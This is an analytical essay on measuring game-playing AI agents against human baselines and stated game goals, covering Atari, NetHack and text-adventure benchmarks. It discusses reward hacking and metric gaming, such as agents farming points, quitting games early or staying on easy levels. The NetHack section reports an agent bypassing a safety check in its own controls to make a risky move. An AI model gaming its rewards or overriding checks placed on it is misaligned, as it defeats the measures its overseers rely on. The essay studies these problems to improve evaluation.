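In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline in all 57 games of the standard Atari set. This was a real advance, since five agents in the dueling-network paper had all scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are hard to find. In *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, Fan and Xiao (2022) describe Agent57 as training a family of policies that explore to different degrees and rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. Fan puts its training at 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years of continuous play, and remarks that no human record can have taken that long because Atari games had not existed for that many years.

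Fan extended the list of world records to all 57 games and used it to test claims of superhuman play. Fan and Xiao's agent GDI-H³ did best by this measure, surpassing 22 of the records after 200 million frames of training, a five-hundredth of what Agent57 used. Its median HNS of 11.5 and mean of 96 were far beyond human level on the usual scale, yet it fell short of the best human score in the other 35 games. Fan and Xiao concluded that agents still have a long way to go before they are really superhuman on Atari.

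The mean hides this shortfall even when records are the reference. Fan gives Agent57 a mean of 1.26 on the record scale and GDI-H³ a mean of 1.54. Both are above 1, the record holders' level, but GDI-H³ beats the record in fewer than half the games, and a few very large wins lift its average. The number of records broken is easier to interpret, but it discards the margins, so an agent that just misses a record counts the same as one that makes no progress.

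Agent57's 57 wins and GDI-H³'s 22 records are compatible because they are measured against different human references. Beating a tester in every game shows that an agent isn't hopeless at any of them, at least in points. Breaking a game's record shows that an agent has reached the top of human performance in that game, which a comparison with the tester can't show.

### Problems with records

A record is the best result of many attempts by many people, while the agent's score is an average. Suppose the record holder in a game averages 60,000 points and once reached 100,000. An agent that plays exactly as well also averages 60,000, but its score normalized to the record is only about 0.6 if random play earns little. A fair comparison would use the agent's best episode and the record, or both players' averages, but nobody has averages for most record holders. An agent's best episode also depends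 on how many episodes it plays, so the evaluator would have to fix that number.

Record holders are also a selected group, since they chose the game and may have spent years on it. A record is therefore a sensible standard for calling an agent "superhuman", but a poor one for comparing it with people in general. The quality of a record depends on how many people have tried for it, so an obscure game may have a weak record simply because few players ever submitted a score.

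Some human records may come from exploits. Unless the record's rules forbid it, a player can submit a score earned by repeating a bug or circling a place where targets reappear, and the formula treats that score like any other. If someone collected as many points as possible by circling the CoastRunners lagoon, their total could become the record, and OpenAI's boat would then score below 1. That score would correctly reflect that a person had collected more points, but it would have nothing to do with racing.

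Records can also stretch the scale too far to be useful. The dueling-network paper's best agent in Video Pinball averaged 479,197 points. This is an HNS of 328 with the later set of human scores, but about 0.0005 with a record 50,000 times the tester's score. An agent with twice the score would get about 0.001, and few readers would notice the improvement. Pong has the opposite problem. Nobody can score more than 21, so if the record is 21, an agent can at most equal it.

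For an evaluator who cares about the goal, the most important limitation of a human record is that it still measures points. Comparing an agent with the record can reveal a bad habit that lowers its score, as in River Raid, where the record shows how many more points a longer flight would earn. But the comparison misses any habit that scores higher than playing properly, so the CoastRunners boat would look superhuman even against a record set by the best racer in the world.

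### Matching the reference to the claim

The professional tester is an adequate reference for the claim that an agent plays about as well as a competent person with a little practice. It is also the only practical choice for comparing a new agent with a decade of published results. For that comparison, the evaluator should use the same set of tester scores as the older papers, or recalculate the older results from their raw scores. The evaluator should describe an agent that beats this reference as "above the professional tester's average", because "superhuman" is too strong.

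A claim about typical players needs a sample of them, such as the ordinary players tested in one online study. A single volunteer is not enough. Bellemare and colleagues' beginner, for example, averaged −2 in Boxing, below random play. With a sample, the evaluator can report the share of people the agent outscores, which is easier to understand than an HNS and remains usable when the average human barely beats random play. The evaluator should state how much practice the sample had, because people improve quickly in their first hours with a game.

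World records are a suitable reference for the claim that an agent plays better than any human has. The evaluator should report the records game by game, say how many the agent broke, and give the date, source and rules for each one. The agent also needs enough time to reach a comparable score. If it is limited to 30 minutes of play and the record took a day, a low score may show only that the agent ran out of time.

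None of these references can support a claim about finishing races or rescuing divers, because such a claim needs data on how often people achieve those goals.

Whichever reference the evaluator chooses, the paper should print the human and random scores for every game, because a citation to Mnih and colleagues no longer identifies a single table. It should state how many people played, how long they practised, how long each episode lasted and where it began, and whether the human score is an average or a best result. It should also give the agent's time limit next to the human's. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* reports that its agents had 30 minutes where Mnih and colleagues gave theirs 5, but readers also need to know whether the human had 30 minutes. The paper should include the agent's raw scores so that readers who doubt the reference can replace it and recalculate.

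## Turning a game's stated goal into a measure

To find out whether an agent rescues divers, an evaluator has to count divers. The evaluator must decide whose account of the game's goal to trust, whether points can diverge from progress toward the goal, which event to count, how to read it from the game, and which values stand for no progress and for success. Emunds and colleagues made these decisions for two Atari games, Seaquest and Kangaroo, and compared several agents on both points and goal progress. Their results also show some faults in the measures.

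### Finding an authority for the goal

The obvious source for a game's goal is its manual. Emunds and colleagues used the manuals to define the goal of Seaquest as rescuing as many divers as possible, and the goal of Kangaroo as getting a mother kangaroo up to her joey on the top platform. A manual is written long before anyone trains an agent, so it can't have been written to favour one agent over another. If the manual is vague, an evaluator can consult the simulator's documentation or experienced players.

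These authorities don't quite agree on the goal of Kangaroo. A players' guide to the arcade version in Creative Computing Video & Arcade Games (1983) gives the object as rescuing the baby, and treats punching monkeys and eating fruit as things to do along the way. On TASVideos' *Kangaroo* page, where players publish highly optimised playthroughs, the default aim is to beat the game as fast as possible. According to the Farama Foundation's *Kangaroo* page in the Arcade Learning Environment documentation, the object is to "score as many points as you can" while helping the mother rescue her baby.

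Accounts of Seaquest differ in the same way. JAXAtari's *Seaquest*, from the documentation of a newer Atari simulator, gives the objective as rescuing as many divers as possible while avoiding and destroying sharks and enemy submarines. The documentation of Gym, an older library of training environments, begins its section on the game's rewards with "Score points are your only reward." The publisher also encouraged players to think in points. A score of 50,000 earned entry to the Activision Sub Club, according to For the Love of Atari (2026), a player's blog.

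Many arcade manuals state that the aim is to score points, which is a serious objection to measuring anything else. If the manual tells players to score as many points as they can, an agent that does so is playing correctly. The score and the goal are then the same, so a second measure would only record the evaluator's own preferences.

The objection holds where points are the only stated aim. Where the text names both points and a rescue, the evaluator can still measure the rescue separately but should word the result carefully. The evaluator can report as fact that the agent never reached the joey, but whether that makes the agent misaligned depends on which aim the evaluator took to be the goal.

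### Checking whether points and goal can come apart

An evaluator can ask whether a player could earn points without getting closer to the goal, or get closer without earning points. In Pong, neither is really possible. As Lu and colleagues explain, a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The final score therefore shows who won and by how much. In Freeway, the goal is to cross the road, and the chicken gets no reward until it has completed a crossing. A separate goal measure would repeat the score in both games. Emunds and colleagues also ran their agents on Pong, Freeway and Breakout, and compared them on those games by HNS alone.

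In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine with a limited supply of oxygen, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers, up to six at a time. According to Gym's list of point values, an enemy is worth 20 points at first and a rescued diver 50. Each time the player surfaces with six divers, the value of an enemy rises by 10 points, up to 90, and the value of a diver rises by 50, up to 1,000. Any oxygen left on surfacing earns a bonus.

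In Seaquest, an agent can keep earning 20 points a shot without picking up any divers, and one that has picked up five has earned no points for them. In JAXAtari's source code, the submarine also earns an enemy's points by crashing into that enemy, although the crash destroys the submarine.

Over a long game, however, rescuing divers also raises the score. For the Love of Atari advises players always to put the divers first, because each full load increases the points available later. The first delivery brings at least 300 points, as much as 15 early kills, and the twentieth brings at least 6,000. An agent that only shoots fails at the goal and misses most of the points.

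Kangaroo has no such link in the descriptions above. Punching monkeys and collecting fruit earn points, and Emunds and colleagues describe agents that do nothing but box monkeys or catch falling apples. An agent can do this without climbing towards the joey, and one that heads straight for the top misses some of these points.

### Choosing an event and reading it from the game

"Rescuing a diver" could refer to more than one event in Seaquest. In the JAXAtari code, the variable `divers_collected` goes up by one when the submarine touches a diver, to a maximum of six. Another variable, `successful_rescues`, counts how often the player has surfaced with all six aboard. The player loses one diver by surfacing with one to five aboard, and loses a life by surfacing with none.

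Under these rules, a running total of pick-ups can keep growing even if the agent never rescues anyone. The agent could pick up one diver, surface to refill its oxygen, lose the diver and go back down for another. An evaluator who used this total to measure the goal would face the same problem as with the score.

Full deliveries are much harder to fake, but they give no credit for partial success. An agent that collects five divers and then runs out of oxygen scores zero, the same as one that collects none. It makes sense to record both deliveries and pick-ups, treating deliveries as the goal and pick-ups as a sign of how close a failing agent came.

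The goal in Kangaroo is for the mother to reach her joey. An evaluator could record whether she does, how high she climbs, or which platforms she reaches. Height rises a little with every jump, whereas reaching a new platform is real progress. The evaluator should record the highest platform reached in each level, because counting every arrival would reward an agent for going up and down the same ladder.

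The evaluator should take the count from the simulator's own variables, not from what the agent perceives. In one test, Emunds and colleagues simulated an unreliable object detector that missed objects 10 percent of the time, leaving the agents with the reading from the previous time step. Every reading also contained random errors. A count based on those observations would mix the agent's mistakes with the detector's. The evaluator also has to add up the increases in `divers_collected` as they happen, because the variable never exceeds six and its value at the end of an episode is a poor measure of a long game.

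### Setting a floor and a ceiling

A raw count becomes a percentage once the evaluator has fixed both ends of the scale. If $G$ is the agent's count, $G_0$ the count of an agent that makes no progress, and $G_1$ the count at which the goal is complete, then

$$P = \frac{G - G_0}{G_1 - G_0}.$$

This measure has the same form as the HNS, but its upper end is the goal instead of a person's performance. The lower end should come from running an idle agent and a random one, because either may get a positive count by accident. For example, an agent that never moves in Kangaroo still stands on a platform, and a submarine moving at random in Seaquest will bump into some divers.

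The most an agent can achieve in each level of Kangaroo is to reach the joey. Seaquest has no such maximum because divers keep appearing for as long as the player survives, so it is better to report the number of rescues together with the time limit.

### How the NEXUS experiment worked

Emunds and colleagues developed NEXUS, a system that divides a game into skills and decides from moment to moment which one to use. For Seaquest, the skills are fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing. Each skill has its own reward and a separate neural network that learns from it. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4o the manual, used it to propose the skills, their rewards and the rules for choosing between them, and then revised its proposals.

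NEXUS comes in three versions, which differ in how they choose a skill. The neural version learns the choice from game points. The symbolic version follows fixed rules, for example to surface when oxygen is low or six divers are aboard. In the neuro-symbolic version, rules determine which skills are allowed at each moment, and a network trained on game points picks one of them.

The main comparisons are with PPO and PQN, a recent relative of DQN. Both are general-purpose learning methods, trained here on points alone. All agents played in JAXAtari, a much faster reimplementation of the Atari games, and received the positions of objects instead of the screen image. Training lasted 200 million frames, and according to the paper, its figures come from six training runs. The paper also includes NUDGE and BlendRL, two earlier agents that rely on detailed hand-written rules for individual actions.

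### Kangaroo: similar points, different progress

The table gives averages and standard deviations across training runs. The HNS column uses the standard reference scores for Kangaroo, 52 points for random play and 3,035 for human play. These scores come from the original game, so they may not fit the reimplementation exactly.

| Agent | Points | HNS | Level completion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 550.0 ± 353.6 | 0.17 | 33.3 ± 0.0 |
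| PQN | 949.7 ± 279.9 | 0.30 | 47.3 ± 0.4 |
| NEXUS (neural) | 1,889.0 ± 1,770.6 | 0.62 | 70.6 ± 28.8 |
| NEXUS (symbolic) | 1,030.3 ± 553.3 | 0.33 | 83.8 ± 2.6 |
| NEXUS (neuro-symbolic) | 909.4 ± 519.1 | 0.29 | 85.6 ± 12.8 |
| NUDGE | 1,522.2 ± 661.9 | 0.49 | 110.0 ± 17.3 |
| BlendRL | 1,955.6 ± 887.8 | 0.64 | 101.7 ± 2.9 |

The two measures rank the first five agents differently. Neural NEXUS comes first on points but third on completion. The neuro-symbolic version comes first on completion and fourth on points, just behind PQN.

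Much of this reordering could be chance. With six runs each, the 40-point difference between PQN and neuro-symbolic NEXUS has a standard error of about 240 points, so it's unclear from these data which scores higher. Neural NEXUS scores 980 points higher than the neuro-symbolic version (standard error about 750) and 15 percentage points lower on completion (standard error about 13), but neither difference is reliable.

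PQN and neuro-symbolic NEXUS differ in completion by 38 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5. The experiment shows that two agents with practically the same score (HNS of 0.30 and 0.29) can differ greatly in how far they climb, though it doesn't establish that the better scorer climbs less. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have had no reason to suspect this difference.

PPO's figures may come from fewer runs than the others. Two runs with 300 and 800 points would give its average of 550 and standard deviation of 353.6. Its results in an easier version of the game, 150 ± 212.1, would likewise fit two runs with 0 and 300 points.

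SCoBots, an earlier interpretable agent whose scores Emunds and colleagues include for comparison, has the most points in Kangaroo but no completion figure. It averages 2,776.6 points, an HNS of 0.91, but scores 0 in the version without monkeys and projectiles. It may have earned its nearly human score by fighting and hardly climbed, but without a record of the platforms it reached, this is only a guess.

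### What the Kangaroo percentage means

PPO's completion is exactly 33.3 percent in every run. Emunds and colleagues describe the measure as the number of platforms reached but don't explain how they convert it into a percentage. If three platforms make 100 percent, PPO gets credit for one, which may be the platform where the kangaroo starts. PPO also gets 33.3 percent in every run of the easier version, as one would expect of an agent that never leaves the start. A run with an idle agent would show whether the starting platform counts, but the paper doesn't report one.

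If 33.3 percent is the floor, the formula above lowers PQN from 47.3 to 21 percent and neuro-symbolic NEXUS from 85.6 to 78 percent. NEXUS still ranks higher, but its percentage is now 3.7 times PQN's instead of 1.8 times.

Some values are above 100 percent, probably because the count continues when an agent rescues the joey and goes on to another level. In that case, an average of 85.6 percent doesn't mean that the agent completes 85.6 percent of its levels, because runs that get into a second level can make up for runs that never finish the first. An average of 100 percent could come from runs that all reach the joey and stop there, or from a mixture in which half the runs stay at 33.3 percent and half get to 166.7. The share of episodes in which the mother reaches the joey would be easier to interpret, with later levels counted separately.

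The version without threats shows another advantage of recording progress as well as points. PQN's score falls by 64 percent, from 949.7 to 338.9, while its completion only falls from 47.3 to 40.5 percent. Removing the monkeys also removed the points for punching them, so the lower score doesn't show that the agent climbs less well. For symbolic NEXUS, completion itself falls a lot, from 83.8 to 52.0 percent, although Emunds and colleagues describe the drops of their rule-based versions in Kangaroo as small.

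### Seaquest: more divers, but few points

In Seaquest, the researchers also tested the trained agents in a version without sharks and enemy submarines.

| Agent | Points | Divers collected | Points without enemies | Divers without enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915.3 ± 101.1 | 6.7 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 4.7 ± 0.6 |
| PQN | 1,361.3 ± 294.6 | 4.8 ± 2.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 4.0 ± 1.5 |
| NEXUS (neural) | 2,100.7 ± 614.5 | 9.2 ± 4.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 6.7 ± 6.8 |
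| NEXUS (symbolic) | 2,229.1 ± 172.9 | 12.4 ± 0.7 | 9,416.7 ± 4,363.2 | 41.0 ± 13.1 |
| NEXUS (neuro-symbolic) | 2,185.6 ± 1,000.1 | 10.8 ± 2.9 | 2,483.3 ± 1,607.7 | 15.3 ± 9.0 |
| NUDGE | 46.7 ± 23.1 | 4.1 ± 0.7 | 113.3 ± 99.6 | 7.3 ± 4.5 |
| BlendRL | 2,138.9 ± 1,636.0 | 15.8 ± 8.6 | 24,755.6 ± 29,438.4 | 55.6 ± 43.0 |

In the ordinary game, the three NEXUS versions beat PPO and PQN on average in both points and divers. For the symbolic version, both leads are far larger than chance would explain. Symbolic NEXUS collects almost twice as many divers as PPO, so an evaluator looking only at diver counts might conclude that it has made a lot of progress.

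All these agents score far below the human references. The later set of references gives 42,054.7 points for Seaquest; the best average in the table is 5.3 percent of that, and PPO's is 2.2 percent. Even against the original set's lower figure of 20,181.8, the best agent gets only 11 percent. At 20 points per enemy, a person would need more than 2,100 kills to reach 42,054.7 through kills alone, which is seven a second for five minutes or more than one a second for thirty minutes. The human player must therefore have delivered many divers, so a diver count of 12.4 is probably poor, though the count alone would not show that.

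Emunds and colleagues call it reward hacking when agents only shoot enemies in Seaquest, but that seems too strong for PPO and PQN, which don't earn much reward. Agents that collect more divers generally score higher too. PPO and PQN seem more likely to have stuck with the first source of points they found and never learned the slower strategy that scores higher. Kangaroo is better evidence that a game's score can fail to reflect progress toward its goal, because PQN matches the points of an agent that climbs much further.

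Shooting doesn't by itself show that an agent has the wrong goal. Neuro-symbolic NEXUS used its diver skill in about 20 percent of steps and its surfacing skill in about 7 percent, so it spent nearly three quarters of its time fighting. It still collected more divers than PPO or PQN.

### Divers collected and divers rescued

In the version of Seaquest without enemies, PPO collects 4.7 divers on average and scores nothing. With no enemies to shoot, points can only come from surfacing with divers and from the oxygen bonus, and a single full delivery is worth at least 300 points. PPO therefore didn't complete a single delivery. The same goes for PQN and neural NEXUS. The simulator does pay for deliveries, since symbolic NEXUS scored 9,416.7 points in the same version. (Its 41 divers would make up at most six full loads, worth 6,300 points before any oxygen bonus, so the two figures roughly fit.)

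"Divers collected" in this table evidently means pick-ups. Emunds and colleagues also call the measure "divers rescued" and "divers retrieved", which credits agents with more than they did. Neural NEXUS averaged 6.7 pick-ups without enemies, but the submarine holds only six divers, so in at least some episodes it must have lost divers and picked up others, perhaps by surfacing too early. Similarly, NUDGE averages 4.1 divers but only 46.7 points in the ordinary game, so at most about one episode in six can have included a delivery.

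The main result, the diver counts in the ordinary game, therefore shows that NEXUS agents pick up more divers than PPO and PQN agents, but not how many more they rescue. A count of 12.4 pick-ups is consistent with two full deliveries or with none. The scores don't show the number of rescues either, because agents in the ordinary game also earn points by shooting.

Without enemies, the score is the better measure of the goal, because only surfacing with divers can raise it. By that measure, symbolic NEXUS clearly rescues divers, while PPO, PQN and neural NEXUS don't. BlendRL has the highest average score, but its standard deviation is larger than that average. Changing a game in this way can sometimes make the score match the goal, but the result then only describes the agent's behaviour in the changed version.

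### Training on what the evaluator measures

The comparison also has a circularity problem. NEXUS's diver skill gets its reward from the `divers_collected` counter, and the evaluation then counts divers collected. In Kangaroo, its navigation skill is rewarded for moving upwards, and the evaluation counts platforms. PPO and PQN trained only on points, so to some extent the experiment shows that an agent rewarded for picking up divers picks up more of them than an agent rewarded for points.

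The experiment still suggests that a language model can turn a manual into usable rewards with some help. That is useful because, if an evaluator has identified the right goal, rewarding it is a sensible way to get an agent to pursue it. But we can't credit the result to NEXUS's division into skills unless other agents get the same information. One baseline had the two layers without the special rewards, and Emunds and colleagues report that the baselines mostly learned to shoot enemies in Seaquest and to fight threats in Kangaroo. This suggests that the rewards mattered more than the layers.

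A further comparison answers part of the objection, because the skill rewards alone are evidently not enough to match NEXUS. The researchers trained PQN on NEXUS's own skill rewards in three ways. They gave every skill equal weight, let a language model set the weights, or used the symbolic rules to decide which reward applied at each step. All three agents did much worse than NEXUS overall. They learned single skills, such as rescuing divers or surfacing, but couldn't combine them.

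In another test, the researchers kept the skills of neuro-symbolic NEXUS but replaced its learned choice with a random one whenever the rules allowed several skills. Points and goal progress both fell, more in Seaquest than in Kangaroo. So the agents' results also depended on how they chose between skills, not just on having one skill trained on the measured quantity.

Neither test removes the overlap between training and measurement. The researchers describe the PQN agents' failure mainly as low game returns, and an agent that has learned to fetch divers and little else might do quite well on a count of pick-ups. Neural and symbolic NEXUS train on the same skill rewards, but only symbolic NEXUS delivers divers in the version of the game without enemies. Its written rules send it to any available diver when there are no enemies, and make it surface when six are aboard. Neural NEXUS has to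 rely on a choice it learned in a game that rewarded shooting. The symbolic agent's success may therefore reflect the rules it was given more than a goal it learned.

The best remedy is to measure something that the special rewards don't directly reward. For Seaquest, that could be the number of full deliveries. NEXUS's surfacing skill is rewarded for refilling oxygen, whether or not six divers are aboard, so an agent could do well on all its skill rewards without making a delivery. Game points do reward deliveries, but PPO and PQN train on those points too. The measure would also be easy to add, because JAXAtari returns `successful_rescues` during play. In Kangaroo, the share of episodes in which the mother reaches the joey would be a stricter test than platforms. It would be less independent of training, though, because rewarding an agent for moving upwards already leads it towards the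 joey.

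## Measuring progress through long games that are rarely finished

The most direct measure of whether an agent achieves a game's goal is how often it wins. In a very long game, this may not help to compare agents, because none of them wins. Zero wins still limits how good an agent can be, since one that wins none of 4,096 games almost certainly wins fewer than one in a thousand. But an agent that dies in the first room has the same win rate as one that gets halfway. Evaluators then instead use points, or milestones on the way to a win. Researchers have tried both in the dungeon game NetHack and in text adventures from the 1980s.

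### Winning and scoring in NetHack

A NetHack player explores a dungeon of about 50 levels, which the game generates afresh each time. To win, the player must find the Amulet of Yendor deep in the dungeon and carry it back up to the surface and beyond. Players call this ascending. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and a character who dies stays dead. Mastering NetHack can take people years.

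Most research uses the version that Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues built around the original game and described in *The NetHack Learning Environment*. The usual training reward is the change in NetHack's own score. Players earn points for killing monsters, reaching deeper levels, collecting gold and identifying objects, among other things.

Players who win NetHack usually have very high scores. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 6.98 million points in a sample of 20,000 winning human games. But it puts the lowest possible winning score at 12,200, and some experts try to win with as few points as possible.

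An agent can also earn points without getting closer to winning. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, from ICLR Blogposts, explains that new monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent can stay on an easy level and keep killing them. Human players often kill as few monsters as they can, because killing them raises a character's experience level, which makes dangerous monsters more likely later. The post adds that a perfect score maximiser would never finish the game, because there is no limit to the points it could earn. This assumes that the agent never dies or runs out of time, but even a weak agent with little time may score higher by staying where it is safe.

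### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

Hambro and colleagues ran a competition in which teams could enter either a trained agent or a hand-written program. It drew 483 entrants and 631 submissions. The game rotated the starting character, so an agent had to play weak roles such as the Tourist and the Healer as well as strong ones such as the Valkyrie. In the final phase, each submission played 4,096 games. The organisers ranked entries by wins, then median score, then mean score. Since nobody came close to winning, the median score decided the ranking.

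The winner, a hand-written program called AutoAscend, had a median of 5,300 points, nearly three times that of the best entry using a neural network. The organisers considered AutoAscend's score only just above a beginner's. One in 20 of its games as a Valkyrie passed 30,000 points, more than twice the lowest score in a won game, although these games were far from being won.

Some teams deliberately kept their agents on the top levels, away from dangerous monsters. Hambro and colleagues think this contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because an agent that doesn't explore can easily run out of food. Other agents ended a game early once they had enough points. Among the finalists, the second-placed hand-written program and the best neural entry showed signs of this, quitting 44 and 46 percent of their games respectively.

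Ranking agents by median score rewarded them for quitting good games early and for staying on the easy upper levels. Once a game's score has passed the likely median, further points don't improve the agent's rank, and playing on uses up the time allowed for the evaluation. Points from the weakest characters matter more, and those characters survive longest on the upper levels. Ranking by mean score would have removed the reason to quit good games early, but agents could still have earned points by staying on easy levels.

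The ranking put wins first, but winning was so far out of reach that it gave teams no reason to send their agents deeper into the dungeon. The organisers concluded that many teams had raised their scores at the expense of progress through the dungeon, and that future competitions needed a better measure. They suggested giving credit for particular achievements, as the NetHack tournament Junethack does.

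### From human games to a progress measure

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests language models on six games, including NetHack. It uses records of human play, rather than achievements chosen by the researchers, to estimate how much each stage of NetHack is worth.

They started with human games from a large collection called *Dungeons and Data* (2022). For each game, they recorded the dungeon levels and experience levels the player reached, and whether the player won. For each dungeon level $d$, they then calculated

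$$p_D(d) = \frac{\text{games that reached level } d \text{ and ended in a win}}{\text{all games that reached level } d}.$$

They did the same for each experience level $x$, which gives a second curve, $p_X(x)$. They set level 1 on both curves to 0 percent and a win to 100 percent. If an agent's deepest dungeon level in a game is $d^*$ and its highest experience level is $x^*$, its progress is

$$\max\big(p_D(d^*),\ p_X(x^*)\big),$$

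and the benchmark reports the average over several games. Although the scale comes from human games, this is not a human-normalised score, because 100 percent means winning the game and not matching a person.

Every winner has to go down through the dungeon, so the number of eventual winners is the same at each level on the way. The first curve therefore rises only because fewer players reach the deeper levels. If many people die or give up on a particular level, getting past it counts as a big step.

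Suppose the record contains 1,000 human games, of which 20 were wins. All numbers in this table are invented.

| Stage | Games that reached it | Wins among them | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon level 3 | 600 | 20 | 3.3% |
| Dungeon level 10 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Experience level 8 | 160 | 20 | 12.5% |

Suppose one agent, the runner, always heads straight for the stairs and dies on dungeon level 10, still at experience level 1. It gets 20 percent, the higher of 20 for dungeon level and 0 for experience level. A second agent, the fighter, reaches experience level 8 and dies on dungeon level 3. It gets 12.5 percent, the higher of 3.3 for dungeon level and 12.5 for experience level.

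Published averages show how low the real curves are early on. In BALROG's tests, the best single game reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. Gemini 1.5 Pro with images played that game and averaged 0.48 percent over five games, with a standard error of 0.48. The average and standard error are equal only if the other four games scored zero, so the best game must have scored about 2.4 percent.

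Later results in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) put upper limits on other values. Gemma-4-E2B reached the second level in three of 64 games, never got further, and averaged 0.08 percent, so the second level can be worth at most about 1.8 percent. GPT-5 reached level 6 in just over half of its games and level 8 in a quarter, and averaged 4.64 percent, so level 6 can be worth at most about 9 percent and level 8 at most about 19 percent.

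With the real values, a runner who dies on level 8 could get up to 19 percent, while a fighter who stays on the first level and reaches experience level 4 gets at most 2.4 percent.

### Getting deep without getting strong

The runner's result depends on treating it like the people who reached the same level. Most of those people had probably fought their way down and found better equipment, which is why some of them went on to win. An agent that has only run downstairs has done neither. Some of the people in the human average were also weak and died at once, but this was probably much less common among people who reached that depth than it is among agents that run there.

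*Agent Plasticity* (2026), which studies how agents improve through experience, reports that an early version of an agent using Claude Opus 5.5 dug down to dungeon level 11 at experience level 1. With 3 of its 18 hit points left, the agent bypassed a check it had written into its own controls to stop risky prayers, prayed for healing, and died with 576 points.

Only about one in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries reached dungeon level 10, so the digging agent went deeper than almost all of them. BALROG's measure would also give it full credit for dungeon level 11, since its low experience level doesn't reduce the result. The game score is the better guide here. GPT-5 averaged 1,279 points and dungeon level 5.7 in Cupiał and colleagues' tests, so the digging agent had less than half as many points at nearly twice the depth. A later version of the digging agent had 94 hit points and 25,822 game points.

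The digging agent went deeper than it could survive, but it was not necessarily exploiting a measure, since digging is a quick way down and going down is part of winning.

Taking the higher of the two values makes the problem worse, because it always judges an agent by its more flattering result. An evaluator could take the lower value instead, which would put the runner at 0 percent but would also underrate an expert who deliberately stays at a low experience level. A better estimate would use both levels together, based on how often people won after reaching dungeon level 11 at experience level 1. But few human games are likely to match, so the estimate would be very uncertain.

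For the same reason, BALROG's percentage should be read as how far an agent got on a scale made from human games, not as its chance of winning. The highest average in Cupiał and colleagues' main experiments is 5.25 percent, over 192 games. If that were the agent's chance of winning, it should have won about ten of them. It could not have won any, because each game stopped after 5,000 steps, and Cupiał and colleagues also describe their agents as nowhere near solving NetHack.

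### Score, progression and depth side by side

Cupiał and colleagues compared language models that chose NetHack's basic commands one at a time with models that could call ready-made routines, such as exploring a level or going down the stairs. Every agent played a Valkyrie. Across 14 models, the routines raised the average score from 84 to 318 points, BALROG progression from 0.69 to 1.98 percent, and the deepest dungeon level from 1.19 to 2.88, so an evaluator using any one of these measures would have concluded that the routines helped.

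The measures conflict more for individual agents. This table pairs agents with similar scores. "Trained" means the model was also trained with reinforcement learning, with the change in game score as its reward.

| Agent | Score | Progression (%) | Deepest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, basic commands | 171 | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, routines | 178 | 1.59 | 2.48 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, basic commands, trained | 335 | 1.94 | 1.54 |
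| Llama-3.3-70B, routines | 332 | 2.24 | 3.09 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, routines, trained after imitating a larger model | 1,016 | 5.25 | 5.86 |
| GPT-5, routines | 1,279 | 4.64 | 5.73 |

The agents in the first pair are about equal in both score and progression. Yet Gemma-4-31B stayed on the first level in at least 61 of its 64 games, while Llama-3.1-8B usually went deeper. Almost all of Gemma's progression must come from its experience level, which it raised by fighting on the first level. The agents in the second pair also differ much more clearly in depth than in progression.

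BALROG's measure therefore still rewards killing monsters on easy levels, at least in the early game, which is the behaviour that worried the organisers of the 2021 Challenge. Those kills raise the agent's experience level as well as its score. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent is staying near the entrance has to check its dungeon level separately.

The last pair has the best results in the study. GPT-5 leads on score and the trained Qwen model leads on progression, but neither lead is much larger than chance could explain. AutoAscend's median score in 2021 was about four times GPT-5's average, even though AutoAscend also had to play the weak roles. However, its games did not have the 5,000-step limit. *Agent Plasticity* reports a far higher score than either, 25,822 points, but it comes from a single game, and AutoAscend's best Valkyries would have beaten that score.

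An agent may stay near the entrance because it navigates poorly, rather than because it prefers easy points. Training raised the score of Qwen-3.5-4B with basic commands from 36 to 335, but its average depth only rose from level 1.17 to 1.54. The same model with routines, one of which takes the agent down the stairs, went from level 2.45 to 5.51 when trained on the same reward. This suggests that the first agent stayed upstairs largely because it was bad at finding its way, whereas some teams in 2021 chose to keep their agents there.

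BALROG's measure also changes too rarely to be a useful training reward, according to the ICLR post. The post proposes rewarding the agent for each new dungeon tile it sees. Each level has a finite number of tiles, so an agent can't earn reward forever on one level, as it can by killing monsters. The post reports that agents trained this way get much deeper, though it describes this as a qualitative observation. The tile count is a flawed measure of progress because an agent that explores all of three easy levels may score higher than one that goes straight down through six.

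### Checkpoints in text adventures

In a text adventure, the player reads descriptions of the surroundings and types commands such as "open door". The story and puzzles are largely fixed, so an evaluator can list in advance what a player must do to finish. *TEXTQUESTS* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) lists these steps for 25 games by the company Infocom, each of which can take a person more than 30 hours.

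The benchmark's checkpoints are the essential puzzles and other necessary steps in each game. An agent's progress in a game is the largest share of these checkpoints that it has completed at any point, and the benchmark averages this over the 25 games. Agents can return to any earlier position, as human players do with saved games, so an agent that went back to try something else could lose credit for completed checkpoints if progress were measured only from its current position.

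The choice of milestones also affects what a progress score means. For Crafter, a small survival game, BALROG reports the share of 22 achievements an agent has unlocked. Eating a cow counts as much as collecting a diamond, so GPT-4o's score of 33 percent means it unlocked about seven achievements, but not which ones. Phan and colleagues count only steps towards the end of the story, so a high percentage means little of the story remains.

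Each model played every game twice, once with the official hint booklets and once without, for at most 500 steps. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Progress without hints (%) | Games finished | Progress with hints (%) | Games finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 0 | 70.0 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 0 | 61.4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.4 | 0 | 60.5 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8 | 0 | 37.5 | 0 |
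| Qwen 3 Thinking | 15.1 | 0 | 29.8 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8 | 0 | 7.7 | 0 |

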